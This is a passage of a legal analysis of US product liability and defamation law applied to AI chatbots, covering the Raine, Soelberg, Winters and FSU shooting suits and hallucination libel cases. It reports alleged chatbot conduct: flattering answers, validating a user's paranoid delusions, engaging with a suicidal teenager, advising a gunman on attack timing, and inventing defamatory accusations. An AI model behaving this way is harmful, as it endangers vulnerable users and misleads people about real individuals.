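Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if the harm that a safer design would have prevented outweighs the safer design's expense and disadvantages. California tells jurors to consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had. Once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. The court in *Barker* put this burden on the maker because the maker has most of the evidence, as OpenAI does.

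Elsewhere the claimant often has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. According to Bradley (2014), a law firm, some lawyers thought this requirement harmonised design-defect law, while others thought it a betrayal because it brought negligence back into strict liability. The critics have a point, since judges commonly assess carelessness in the same way, by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. One difference is that in a strict liability claim the jury judges the product rather than the people who made it. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week therefore matters more to their negligence claim.

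The states fall roughly into these groups.

| Approach to design defects | Examples |
|---|---|
| Claimant may use either test | California, Pennsylvania, Washington |
| Mainly consumer expectations | Arkansas, Florida, Kansas, Oklahoma |
| Risk-utility, and the claimant must prove an alternative design | Iowa, Louisiana, South Carolina, Texas, Wisconsin |
| Risk-utility, with an alternative design as an important factor | Georgia |
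| A blend, in which consumer expectations can be one factor among several | Illinois |

The line between consumer-expectations states and risk-utility states is blurred. Clune notes that some consumer-expectations states have added elements of the risk-utility test. Bexis (2010), who writes about drug and device litigation, found that Arizona's courts tended to follow the *Restatement (Third)*, while Arkansas had put consumer expectations into a statute.

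Winters may have to fight over which state's law applies. He pleads California law, but he lives in Florida and was most recently the pastor of a church in North Carolina. Florida law would help him, because the state's highest court reaffirmed the consumer-expectations test in 2015 and declined to require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. North Carolina does not allow strict liability in product cases.

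### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations about health in a year. Ten lead to serious injuries, which a jury would value at $10 million each. A safeguard would prevent five of the injuries, but it would cost $20 million a year to run and would block useful answers worth another $15 million to users.

The design without the safeguard fails the test if

$$N \times r \times f \times V > C + W$$

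where $N$ is the number of conversations, $r$ the rate of injury per conversation, $f$ the share of injuries that the safeguard prevents, $V$ the value of each injury, $C$ the running cost and $W$ the value of the answers lost.

Here the safeguard prevents $50 million of harm and costs $35 million, so the design without it is defective. Small changes can reverse the result, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Harm prevented ($ million) | Cost of the safeguard ($ million) | Is the design without it defective? |
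|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | Yes |
| Lost answers are worth 30, not 15 | 50 | 50 | Evenly balanced |
| Lost answers are worth 45 | 50 | 65 | No |
| There are 6 injuries a year, not 10 | 30 | 35 | No |
| There are 20 injuries a year | 100 | 35 | Yes |
| Wrong refusals themselves cause 2 serious injuries | 50 | 55 | No |

The cost of wrong refusals is the hardest number to establish. The $15 million could represent one million wrong refusals (1% of the conversations) at $15 each. A refusal does little harm to someone with a good doctor, but someone without one might miss a warning that would have sent them to hospital, which is why the last row matters.

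The developer cannot defeat the claim by pointing to its chatbot's total benefits. *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases* points out that courts often talk as if juries should weigh a product's total risks against its total benefits, when they mean the costs and benefits of the disputed feature. The safeguard would leave about 99 million conversations unchanged, so the developer cannot count their value against it. By the same logic, the claimant can count only the five injuries out of ten that the safeguard would have prevented. The other five would have happened anyway, so those victims would also have trouble proving causation.

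### Which alternative designs count?

The Raines' most promising alternative design is a filter. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the flags triggered no intervention. They also allege that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. If OpenAI was running most of such a filter, a jury would have little reason to doubt that the design was feasible.

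However, the Raines say the same software gave Adam's final photograph a self-harm score of 0%, so a filter would have had to act on his earlier messages. The copyright comparison is also imperfect, because a user who cannot get a song lyric loses little, while abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal boy may itself be dangerous. The clinicians whose open letter the Raines cite recommended an immediate message saying that ChatGPT is not human and giving a helpline number. That seems an easier alternative to defend than a blanket refusal.

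An earlier version of the product can show that a safer design was possible. But reverting to the old model would lose whatever the new one does better, so a claimant should propose adding the old model's safer rule to the new one. The Raines do roughly this when they argue that OpenAI should have kept its refusal rule.

A later version may come too late, since the alternative must have been available when the company supplied the product. This timing is harder to apply to an online service, because OpenAI supplies it anew each day. A safeguard that became practicable in March 2025 would have been early enough for Adam, even though GPT-4o was already ten months old. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was too late for him. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a 71% reduction in factual problems in health answers with GPT-5.5 Instant. That was ten months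 after Winters's embolism, and a model can be factually accurate but still fail to tell someone to go to hospital.

Claimants will still want juries to hear about later improvements. In reply to the Raines' amended suit, OpenAI told Futurism that it now sends sensitive conversations to "safer models". Federal courts do not admit improvements made after an injury as proof that a product was defective, but a claimant may use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. California has allowed them in strict liability cases since 1974. The federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death and the state suit over his mother's could therefore go to trial with different evidence, though both concern the same conversations.

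If a claimant presents a rival's model as a safer alternative design, the developer may object that it is a different product. Drug companies have had success with a similar objection. Drug & Device Law's *On Alternative Design, Take Two* (2017) recounts the US Supreme Court's reasoning that nobody can redesign a simple molecule, because a changed molecule is a new drug. The analogy is weak because developers can retrain a language model. Still, a claimant would do better to identify the technique that made the rival's model safer than to rely on the model as a whole.

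The most fundamental alternative design is to change which answers the developer rewards during training. If raters prefer flattering answers, the model learns to flatter, and the developer could penalise flattery. Such a change affects every conversation, so its drawbacks are hard to predict without training and testing the model. No bereaved family could afford to do that with GPT-4o, which in Texas would probably defeat their claim unless internal documents showed that OpenAI had tried the alternative. In California, OpenAI would have to justify the training it chose.

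### One answer, or the whole service?

The worked example included every conversation about health. A lawyer could instead ask about one answer, a narrower class of prompts, one version of the model or the whole of ChatGPT, and that choice could decide the case.

Scholars of self-driving cars have faced a similar choice. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that courts can judge an operating system by its fleet's record instead of by a single crash, because the same system drives every car in the fleet. Reed (2024) considers how courts will apply both usual tests for design defects to automated vehicles.

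Judging defects by a fleet's overall record makes sense for cars, which all do the same job. ChatGPT does many jobs, and we cannot infer how it responds to suicidal teenagers from how well it handles recipes. Similarly, a carmaker cannot defend a leaking fuel tank by counting the lives its airbags saved. We also cannot tell from one bad answer whether changing the system would have been worthwhile.

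That favours a class of prompts, but lawyers can manipulate the class. A claimant could narrow it, say to suicidal 16-year-olds after midnight in conversations of more than 300 messages, until the failure rate looked terrible, and the developer could widen it until the rate looked negligible. The alternative design offers a way to choose the class. If the Raines say that OpenAI should have interrupted every conversation its software flagged, the jury should consider all the flagged conversations, including those of novelists and worried friends.

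It also matters which version of the model gave the answers. OpenAI's admission about "disingenuous" answers followed an update to GPT-4o that it released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew within days. Adam had died two weeks earlier, and Winters's dizzy spells began in June. The plaintiffs in both cases can argue that GPT-4o gave flattering answers before and after that update, but the admission does not prove it.

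It also matters whether the test includes the user, because product liability law covers foreseeable use, and it is foreseeable that patients will forget to mention symptoms. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants. When chatbots were given the full clinical details directly, they identified the right condition in 94% of cases. People who consulted the chatbots themselves chose the right course of action less than half the time, partly because they left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask about them.

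### Safe compared with what?

No US test for defects requires a perfect product. A human professional may seem a fairer standard, and Ryan Abbott proposed something like it in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He argued that once a computer is safer than a reasonable person doing the same job, courts should judge its conduct under negligence, as they would a person's, instead of applying strict liability. Geistfeld suggested a stricter threshold for self-driving cars, requiring makers to show that the cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones.

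OpenAI might welcome a human standard in *Winters*, because emergency workers also failed to spot the danger. They examined the user after he collapsed at church and told him that his condition appeared stable. But they saw him once, whereas ChatGPT advised him for weeks as he got worse. Even if a model outperforms most doctors on average, it may still make mistakes that no doctor would make.

Under product liability law, the test for a defect also isn't usually whether the product is better than a person. Cars are safer than horses in many ways, but a car can still have a defective fuel tank. Human performance is more useful as evidence of utility, because it shows what users would lose without the chatbot. The Oxford study counts against the chatbots' utility, since its participants did no better with them than with an ordinary web search.

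The safest rival model is too demanding a standard. If every model less safe than that one were defective, all but one developer would be liable, and the safest model might change every few weeks. The *Restatement (Third)* requires a reasonable alternative, not the safest one. A rival's better results are still good evidence of what was feasible at the time, especially if several rivals achieved them.

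### Test results and replayed conversations

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. The Raines rely on the card for GPT-5. By their reading, GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when given single prompts, but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. They argue that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, which made it look safe.

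Testers often choose difficult prompts, so the lower score does not mean that ChatGPT failed a quarter of the suicidal people who used it. Unless the two tests contained the same prompts, harder prompts could also explain part of the drop. The result still helps the Raines because it supports their claim that long conversations were a weak point that single-prompt tests could not detect. If OpenAI ran multi-turn tests before April 2025, its internal results would be better evidence than a card it published in August.

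Winters cites a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways, producing 960 responses. According to ArentFox Schiff, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, and its crisis message did not appear in ten of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health was also much more likely to change its advice when the case description included false reassurance.

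These are alarming failure rates for a health product, but Winters did not use ChatGPT Health. He alleges that ChatGPT Health shares GPT-4o's architecture, and OpenAI can answer that later training changed how it behaves. The study's cases were also short written descriptions, while his conversations went on for months. The study makes it more plausible that GPT-4o would miss an emergency, but it does not show how often it did.

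Replaying the claimant's own conversation would be more direct. An expert could load the same model version with the same system instructions, stored memories, filters and temperature, enter the conversation up to the harmful reply, and regenerate the reply many times. If the model encouraged Winters to stay at home in 40 of 100 replays, that would be strong evidence of a tendency in the design. If it never did so in 10,000, his lawyers would have to argue that the reply was very rare, that something had broken that day, or that the records were incomplete.

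A small number of replays proves little. If the true chance of a harmful reply is 1%, an expert who runs the conversation 100 times still has a 37% chance of seeing none. When $n$ trials produce no failures, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. To show that a failure is rarer than the one injury per 10 million conversations in the invented example, a developer would need about 30 million test conversations without a failure. Records of real use, which the developer also holds, would therefore matter as much as laboratory tests.

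An expert also needs access to the model, and companies withdraw old models. According to ArentFox Schiff, Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it. Both sides would presumably want to replay his conversations on the model before that happened.

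## Do warnings, misuse or the user's own act free the developer from liability?

A claimant who shows that a chatbot was defective must also prove that the defect caused the harm. In most of the death cases, the last person to act was the user, who killed himself or someone else. AI companies therefore argue that the death would have happened without the chatbot, that the user was responsible for it, or that he had ignored a warning or broken the terms of use. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on any of these arguments in the suits over Adam Raine, the Soelberg deaths or the Florida State University shooting.

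### Would it have happened anyway?

The first part of causation is factual. In California, jurors decide whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The defect need not be the only cause, but it isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

OpenAI relied on this in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the company's claim that Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

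An earlier illness is not in itself a defence, because someone who injures an unusually fragile person is liable for all the resulting harm, even if a sturdier person would have been unharmed. But the illness makes it harder to say what would have happened without the chatbot. The 100 referrals help both sides, because they show that a safeguard was working but also that the system repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation.

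Statistics alone might not be enough for a family. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 comparable teenagers would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and 15 in 100,000 with one. The relative risk, $R$, is 1.5, and the chance that the chatbot caused any one of the 15 deaths is roughly

$$\frac{R-1}{R} = \frac{0.5}{1.5} \approx 33\%$$

A claimant must usually show that causation is more likely than not, which on these figures alone would require a relative risk above two. Some courts have applied that threshold in suits over drugs. But unlike most drug claimants, the families suing OpenAI have a record of what the user was thinking and how the product responded. Adam's message that he wanted somebody to find out and stop him is better evidence about him than any population average.

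### When the last act is a suicide or a crime

The second part of causation is whether the harm was foreseeable enough to hold the defendant responsible. Judges traditionally treated suicide as a new cause that relieved an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger killed himself eight months after a train collision that, his executors said, had driven him insane. The US Supreme Court ruled for the railway because suicide was not a result anyone would expect from a collision.

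Courts have since made exceptions beyond the one for hospitals with custody of a patient. A defendant may be liable for a suicide if its carelessness caused a mental illness that left the victim unable to resist the suicidal impulse. A California appeals court held in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) that a defendant may also be liable if it deliberately caused severe distress that led to the suicide.

A third party's crime also usually breaks the chain of causation, unless the risk of such a crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a railway carried a young woman past her station and left her to walk back through an area known to be dangerous, where two men raped her. Virginia's highest court held that the railway could be liable.

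Words can create this kind of risk. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station because the contest encouraged reckless driving. In the Ozzy Osbourne case, the appeals court distinguished *Weirum* partly because nobody had urged particular listeners to act in real time. A chatbot company would find that distinction harder to rely on, since a chatbot responds to a particular user in real time.

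OpenAI has a good Californian precedent of its own in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old who killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide. If a pastor who knows a troubled man personally has no such duty, it is hard to see why a software company would. The Raines would answer that the pastors only failed to prevent a death, whereas they allege that ChatGPT helped cause one.

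Garcia conceded before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that control over an app aimed at minors was enough, but in a pretrial ruling Judge Conway found that she had cited no authority for this. Her negligence claim survived only on the broader principle of foreseeable risk, because she alleged that the defendants had known of the app's dangers.

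That ruling was about duty. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), on which Conway relied, Florida's highest court explained that duty depends on whether the defendant created a general zone of risk. Causation depends on whether the particular injury was foreseeable, and a jury usually decides that. At trial, Garcia would therefore have needed more evidence than the warning by Google's staff that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because someone could foresee that without foreseeing a suicide.

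### Two estates and one chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, is suing OpenAI in the San Francisco court. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, is suing in federal court. Both allege that, over hundreds of hours, GPT-4o confirmed Soelberg's belief that people around him were spying on him and trying to kill him.

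The estates are suing separately because their interests conflict, and the same lawyers could hardly argue for both. OpenAI has a strong incentive to tell the jury in the bank's case that the killer was mostly to blame, and the bank could also seek damages from the killer's estate.

They also have to prove different things. Lyons must explain the suicide, and her law firm, Hagens Berman, acknowledges that Soelberg's mental health had been declining since 2018, a period that included a divorce, unsafe drinking and suicidal actions. OpenAI can therefore make much the same argument about him as about Adam Raine. But if Lyons can show that ChatGPT deepened his psychosis until he could not control himself, her claim may fall under the old exception for suicides caused by mental illness.

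The bank must show that a killing was foreseeable, and the content of the delusion helps its case. If ChatGPT agreed with a man that his mother was trying to kill him, violence against her was easier to foresee than violence against a stranger.

Judge Seeborg relied on this difference in April 2026, when he refused to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit. He wrote that whether the model encouraged harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. OpenAI might also have known about one risk but not the other, which matters to a failure-to-warn claim. He added that OpenAI had "repeatedly" misstated the law by suggesting that he had to defer to the state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

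Hagens Berman's website accurately lists the order as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but Seeborg, unlike Conway in *Garcia*, did not rule on whether the plaintiff, Lyons, had a valid claim.

### The Florida State University shooting

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University involve a crime against strangers, so the causal chain is longer. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Vandana Joshi alleges that the accused gunman, a student, Phoenix Ikner, uploaded photographs of his guns, and that ChatGPT identified them and explained how to use them. She says he was still consulting it in his parked car just before the attack. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, was on campus working for a catering company. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT also advised on where and when an attack would claim the most victims.

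OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT had given the Florida State University gunman "factual responses" that anyone could have found in public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal (PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). In court, the company has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

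Joshi's case is stronger for some of ChatGPT's answers than for others. She alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner how to load and fire a shotgun, but also that the shotgun failed to discharge, so those instructions injured nobody. The advice about his handgun is the kind a manual contains. The advice on timing may matter more, because Chabba might not have been there at another hour. But a student could have worked out for himself when the student union was busy.

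Joshi also argues that ChatGPT should have alerted a person who could have called the police. If the earlier conversations were as revealing as she says, an alert might well have prevented the attack, but a legal duty on OpenAI to raise one would be hard to establish. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused to follow it in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), holding that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn his patient's victim.

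Joshi might do better to compare OpenAI to the shop in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997). The Florida Supreme Court held that a retailer could be liable for selling a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The shop had helped to create the danger, and its clerk could see the buyer's condition. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI saw Ikner's messages, so Joshi would have to persuade a court that a company should know what its own system could have detected. She alleges that the conversations would have led "any thinking human" to see what was coming, though that is easier to believe in hindsight.

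More suits followed. In August 2026, Reese Gourley, a survivor of the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the fatal attack (Sutton, 2026).

Florida filed its own suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state is suing under consumer-protection law, so it can focus on what OpenAI told the public and does not have to prove, in the way Joshi does, that a particular answer led to a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix describe a similar approach in the eight state suits from October, which mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents.

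### When is a warning enough?

A warning is often all that a maker can offer, because some dangers, such as a kitchen knife's sharp edge, can't be removed without making the product useless. An adequate warning must describe the danger clearly and reach someone who can act on it. A user who reads under the chat box that the chatbot can make mistakes might expect it to get a date wrong, but a parent wouldn't learn from that line that the chatbot may discuss suicide with her son for months.

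The claimant must also show that a better warning would have changed the outcome. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a claim for failure to warn fails if the claimant did not read the existing warning or already knew of the risk. The defendants argued that Garcia had to show she habitually read software warnings or used parental controls. Conway found no authority for requiring this at the pleading stage. It was enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known of the danger.

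It is believable that Garcia would have acted on a warning, since she and Sewell's father had confiscated his phone five days before he died. But Sewell found the phone, so a jury might have doubted whether a warned parent could have kept him off the app. A warning would have had a better chance of working before he became dependent on it.

In the other two cases, a conventional warning would have helped less. A notice about errors will not deter a man who believes that his chatbot has uncovered a plot against him, and his mother never used the service. Joshi also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn the public about ChatGPT's dangers, but it is hard to see how such a warning would have changed what Chabba did.

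### Warnings and safer designs

Older and newer statements of US law differ on whether a good warning excuses a dangerous design. The commentary to section 402A says that a seller may assume people will follow a warning, and that a product that is safe when they do is not defective. The *Restatement (Third)* rejects this and requires a maker to design a danger out of the product when it reasonably can, instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

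The Supreme Court of Texas chose the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a label on the tyre warning that this could kill him, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld a verdict for him because the maker could have used a stronger design that competitors had already adopted. The court reasoned that people sometimes miss or forget even a clear warning.

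This favours claimants in chatbot cases, since a person in a mental health crisis is less likely to follow a warning than a trained mechanic. But the claimant would still need to show a workable alternative design.

A chatbot's outputs can also contradict its warnings. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a drug maker printed warnings about a dangerous antibiotic, but its sales staff promoted the drug so vigorously that doctors took less notice of the warnings. The Supreme Court of California let a jury find that the promotion had cancelled them out.

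The comparison fits Scott Winters's case quite well. If he proves that ChatGPT called his decision to stay away from hospital "incredibly brave", OpenAI will find it hard to rely on a general notice telling users to check important information. The comparison fits the case against Character.AI even better. The app displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, but according to Garcia, many of the characters insisted that they were real people. Jurors might think that a lonely 14-year-old would believe the character he was talking to over a reminder in small print.

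A chatbot's contradiction of a warning matters only if the user believed the chatbot. Conway noted that Garcia alleged Sewell thought the characters were real, but not that he thought the therapist characters were licensed.

### Breaking the terms of use

OpenAI also pleaded that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to get a parent's consent, and prohibited all users from seeking help with self-harm or bypassing the safeguards. They also included an instruction not to treat ChatGPT's answers as the only source of truth.

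In product liability, misuse is a defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. People stand on chairs, for example, so a chair must bear a standing person's weight. OpenAI's rule against discussing self-harm suggests that it expected users to do so, as does the software it used to detect such messages. The misuse defence is stronger when a user worked hard to defeat a safeguard, for instance by pretending to write a novel. Even then, the maker could have foreseen the misuse if the trick was well known and easy to block.

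Terms of use are no more likely to protect the developer as a contract. A seller generally cannot use standard terms to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. OpenAI had no user agreement with Suzanne Adams or Tiru Chabba to rely on.

### Proving what the chatbot did

A chat log can show what the model wrote to the user, even if the model would never write the same thing again. In the Raine case, OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both sides have an interest in choosing favorable passages, so a jury may need to read months of conversation.

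The company normally holds the complete logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) describes a copyright suit in which a judge ordered OpenAI, despite its privacy objections, to give newspaper companies 20 million conversations with users' identities removed. An estate that asks for the dead person's own conversations should have an easier time. First County Bank is asking for those of another person, Soelberg, and its complaint quoted exchanges he had posted on social media.

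An expert can replay a logged conversation with the missing safeguard added, but after the first new reply the expert can only guess how the user would have responded, and everything afterwards depends on that guess. Replays are therefore more useful for proving a defect than for proving that the defect caused a death. To decide causation, jurors will have to rely partly on experts in suicide, as they do when a family sues a hospital over a patient's suicide.

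Companies may also retire a model before anyone sues. According to *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, OpenAI announced three days before the shooting that it would withdraw a preview of GPT-4.5, and planned to retire it in July 2025, ten months before Joshi filed her complaint. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. But unless the company meant to keep lost electronic records from the other side, a federal judge cannot tell jurors to presume that those records were unfavourable to it.

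### Sharing the blame

Jurors can often find both the user and the company at fault. In *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, the lawyer Yaghoubtil says courts have yet to test how to divide liability between AI companies and their users.

How fault affects damages depends heavily on state law. California reduces an injured person's damages by his share of the fault, even in strict liability. Florida does the same but awards nothing if he was more than 50% at fault. When someone else's crime contributed to the harm, a careless company in California pays all of the financial losses but only its own share of other losses, such as lost companionship. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's highest court refused to let a careless shopping centre reduce its share of the damages by blaming a gunman.

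Suppose a jury values a death at $10 million, including $1 million in financial loss, and puts 60% of the fault on the user and 40% on the developer for carelessness.

| Who died? | Developer pays in California | Developer pays in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| The user, by suicide | $4 million | Nothing |
| Someone the user killed | $4.6 million | Possibly the full $10 million |

A bereaved family could argue that the user's suicide should not count as his fault at all. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court accepted this argument for a hospital patient because the staff had a duty to stop her from harming herself. The argument is harder to make against a company that never took the user into its care. Still, it would be strange for a court to find that a chatbot should not have encouraged a boy to kill himself, and then to reduce his parents' damages because he did.

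Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A business that deploys an AI agent therefore could not escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can blame other people. OpenAI may therefore argue that Adam Raine was already ill, or that Soelberg was responsible for killing his mother. It is less clear how the statute treats a company's claim that no reasonable test would have revealed how its model would behave. The statute allows evidence about foreseeability, but this claim can sound much like saying that the AI acted by itself. It is also uncertain whether the statute applies to deaths in 2025, before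 it took effect.

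## What can be claimed for false statements, lost money and lost data?

Most of the suits described so far concern deaths and serious injuries. A model can also damage a reputation, cost a customer a refund or delete a company's records, but US product liability law seldom compensates people for those losses. They usually have to sue for defamation, negligent misrepresentation or breach of contract instead.

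### The economic-loss rule

Under the economic-loss rule, a claimant generally cannot use product liability law to recover purely financial losses or the value of the defective product itself. Justice Traynor helped establish the rule in *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), two years after *Greenman*. A haulier had bought a truck that bounced violently. Traynor thought that a manufacturer should be liable for physical injuries regardless of the contract, but that buyers and sellers can bargain over how well a truck performs. The haulier still recovered his payments and lost profits under the manufacturer's written warranty.

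Financial losses also spread further than physical ones. If a chatbot used by thousands of businesses fails for a day, they lose sales, and their suppliers may too. The developer could hardly predict the total loss, but each business can roughly estimate its own.

The rule does not protect a maker whose product damages other property. If following a chatbot's wiring advice causes a house fire, the owner has suffered property damage. It is less clear whether deleted data counts as property damage. Two federal courts reached different conclusions in insurance disputes. In 2000, a court in Arizona held that a power cut had caused physical damage when it wiped programming from a company's computers. In 2003, an appeals court said that data is not tangible property. The EU's revised directive expressly covers destroyed data, unless the owner used it for professional purposes.

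### Defamation when nobody chose the words

Defamation law has its own rules for harm to reputation, which is neither bodily injury nor property damage. A claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about him to somebody else, and usually that it harmed him. He must also prove fault, which generally means at least negligence if he is a private person and "actual malice" if he is a public figure. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

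When a newspaper prints a libel, a court can ask what the reporter and the editor knew, but nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answers before users do. A claimant can therefore look for fault in how the company built and tested the model, or in how it responded after someone reported a false statement.

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, mainly tried the first approach. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not read documents online. When he persisted, it wrote that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the group. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was untrue. When he and Walters each tried the request the next day,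 ChatGPT described a different lawsuit and did not mention Walters, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023).

The Georgia court refused to dismiss Walters's suit in January 2024, without giving reasons. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, it granted OpenAI summary judgment, finding that there was nothing for a jury to decide. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had admitted the answer did him no harm. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

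The ruling on fault matters most for later cases. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake, however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not rebut this. A later claimant would need to name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. Goldman adds that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard, so it will usually meet that standard.

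Walters compared OpenAI, with its disclaimers, to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). He had a point, because if a general warning always defeated a claim, nobody could sue over a chatbot's falsehoods. But the ruling can be read more narrowly, since ChatGPT had told Riehl specifically that it could not open the document, and he was already familiar with the lawsuit. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges in the Munich case over Google's AI Overviews rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

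### Starbuck and Wolf River

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google depends more on notice. In the July 2026 opinion that let the suit proceed, Judge Adams described Starbuck's attempts to get the company to act. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee who had tried to help him then wrote that she had failed and resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came later, between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of rape and a claim that he pleaded guilty over a shooting, and Google does not argue that any of them is true.

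Adams had not seen the letters, but she reasoned that they might have listed the same falsehoods and reached employees who could have stopped the false output and did nothing. That possibility was enough to defeat a motion to dismiss in Delaware, where a claim need only be conceivable. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion featuring Eugene Volokh, calls the state's pleading rules unusually permissive. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of what the people responsible for the output actually knew.

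Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia judge had decided that case on evidence. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers because nothing before her showed which users had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck did allege that one person had approached him believing, because of Google's AI, that he had joined the January 2021 Capitol riot.

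Some of Starbuck's other allegations look weak. He says Google's AI admitted to giving 2,843,917 people false information about him, and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias". Adams would not rule this out without evidence. But a language model can invent precise numbers just as it can invent criminal convictions, and Starbuck's own complaint is that this one makes things up. Google's logs would be much better evidence of who read what.

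Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, seems to have the strongest evidence of harm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024. They told the company that Google searches had led them to believe it had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but there had been no such suit. If those customers testify, they can prove both that they believed the statement and that it cost Wolf River money. Google could still argue that a reasonable reader would have checked, but that is harder to argue when several customers did not.

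Wolf River is probably a private figure. If so, it can win by proving that Google was negligent, without showing that Google knew of the error before the customers cancelled. Wolf River's complaint, filed in March 2025, put Google on notice, so fault would be easier to prove if Google repeated the error after that.

### Is a defamatory answer a design defect?

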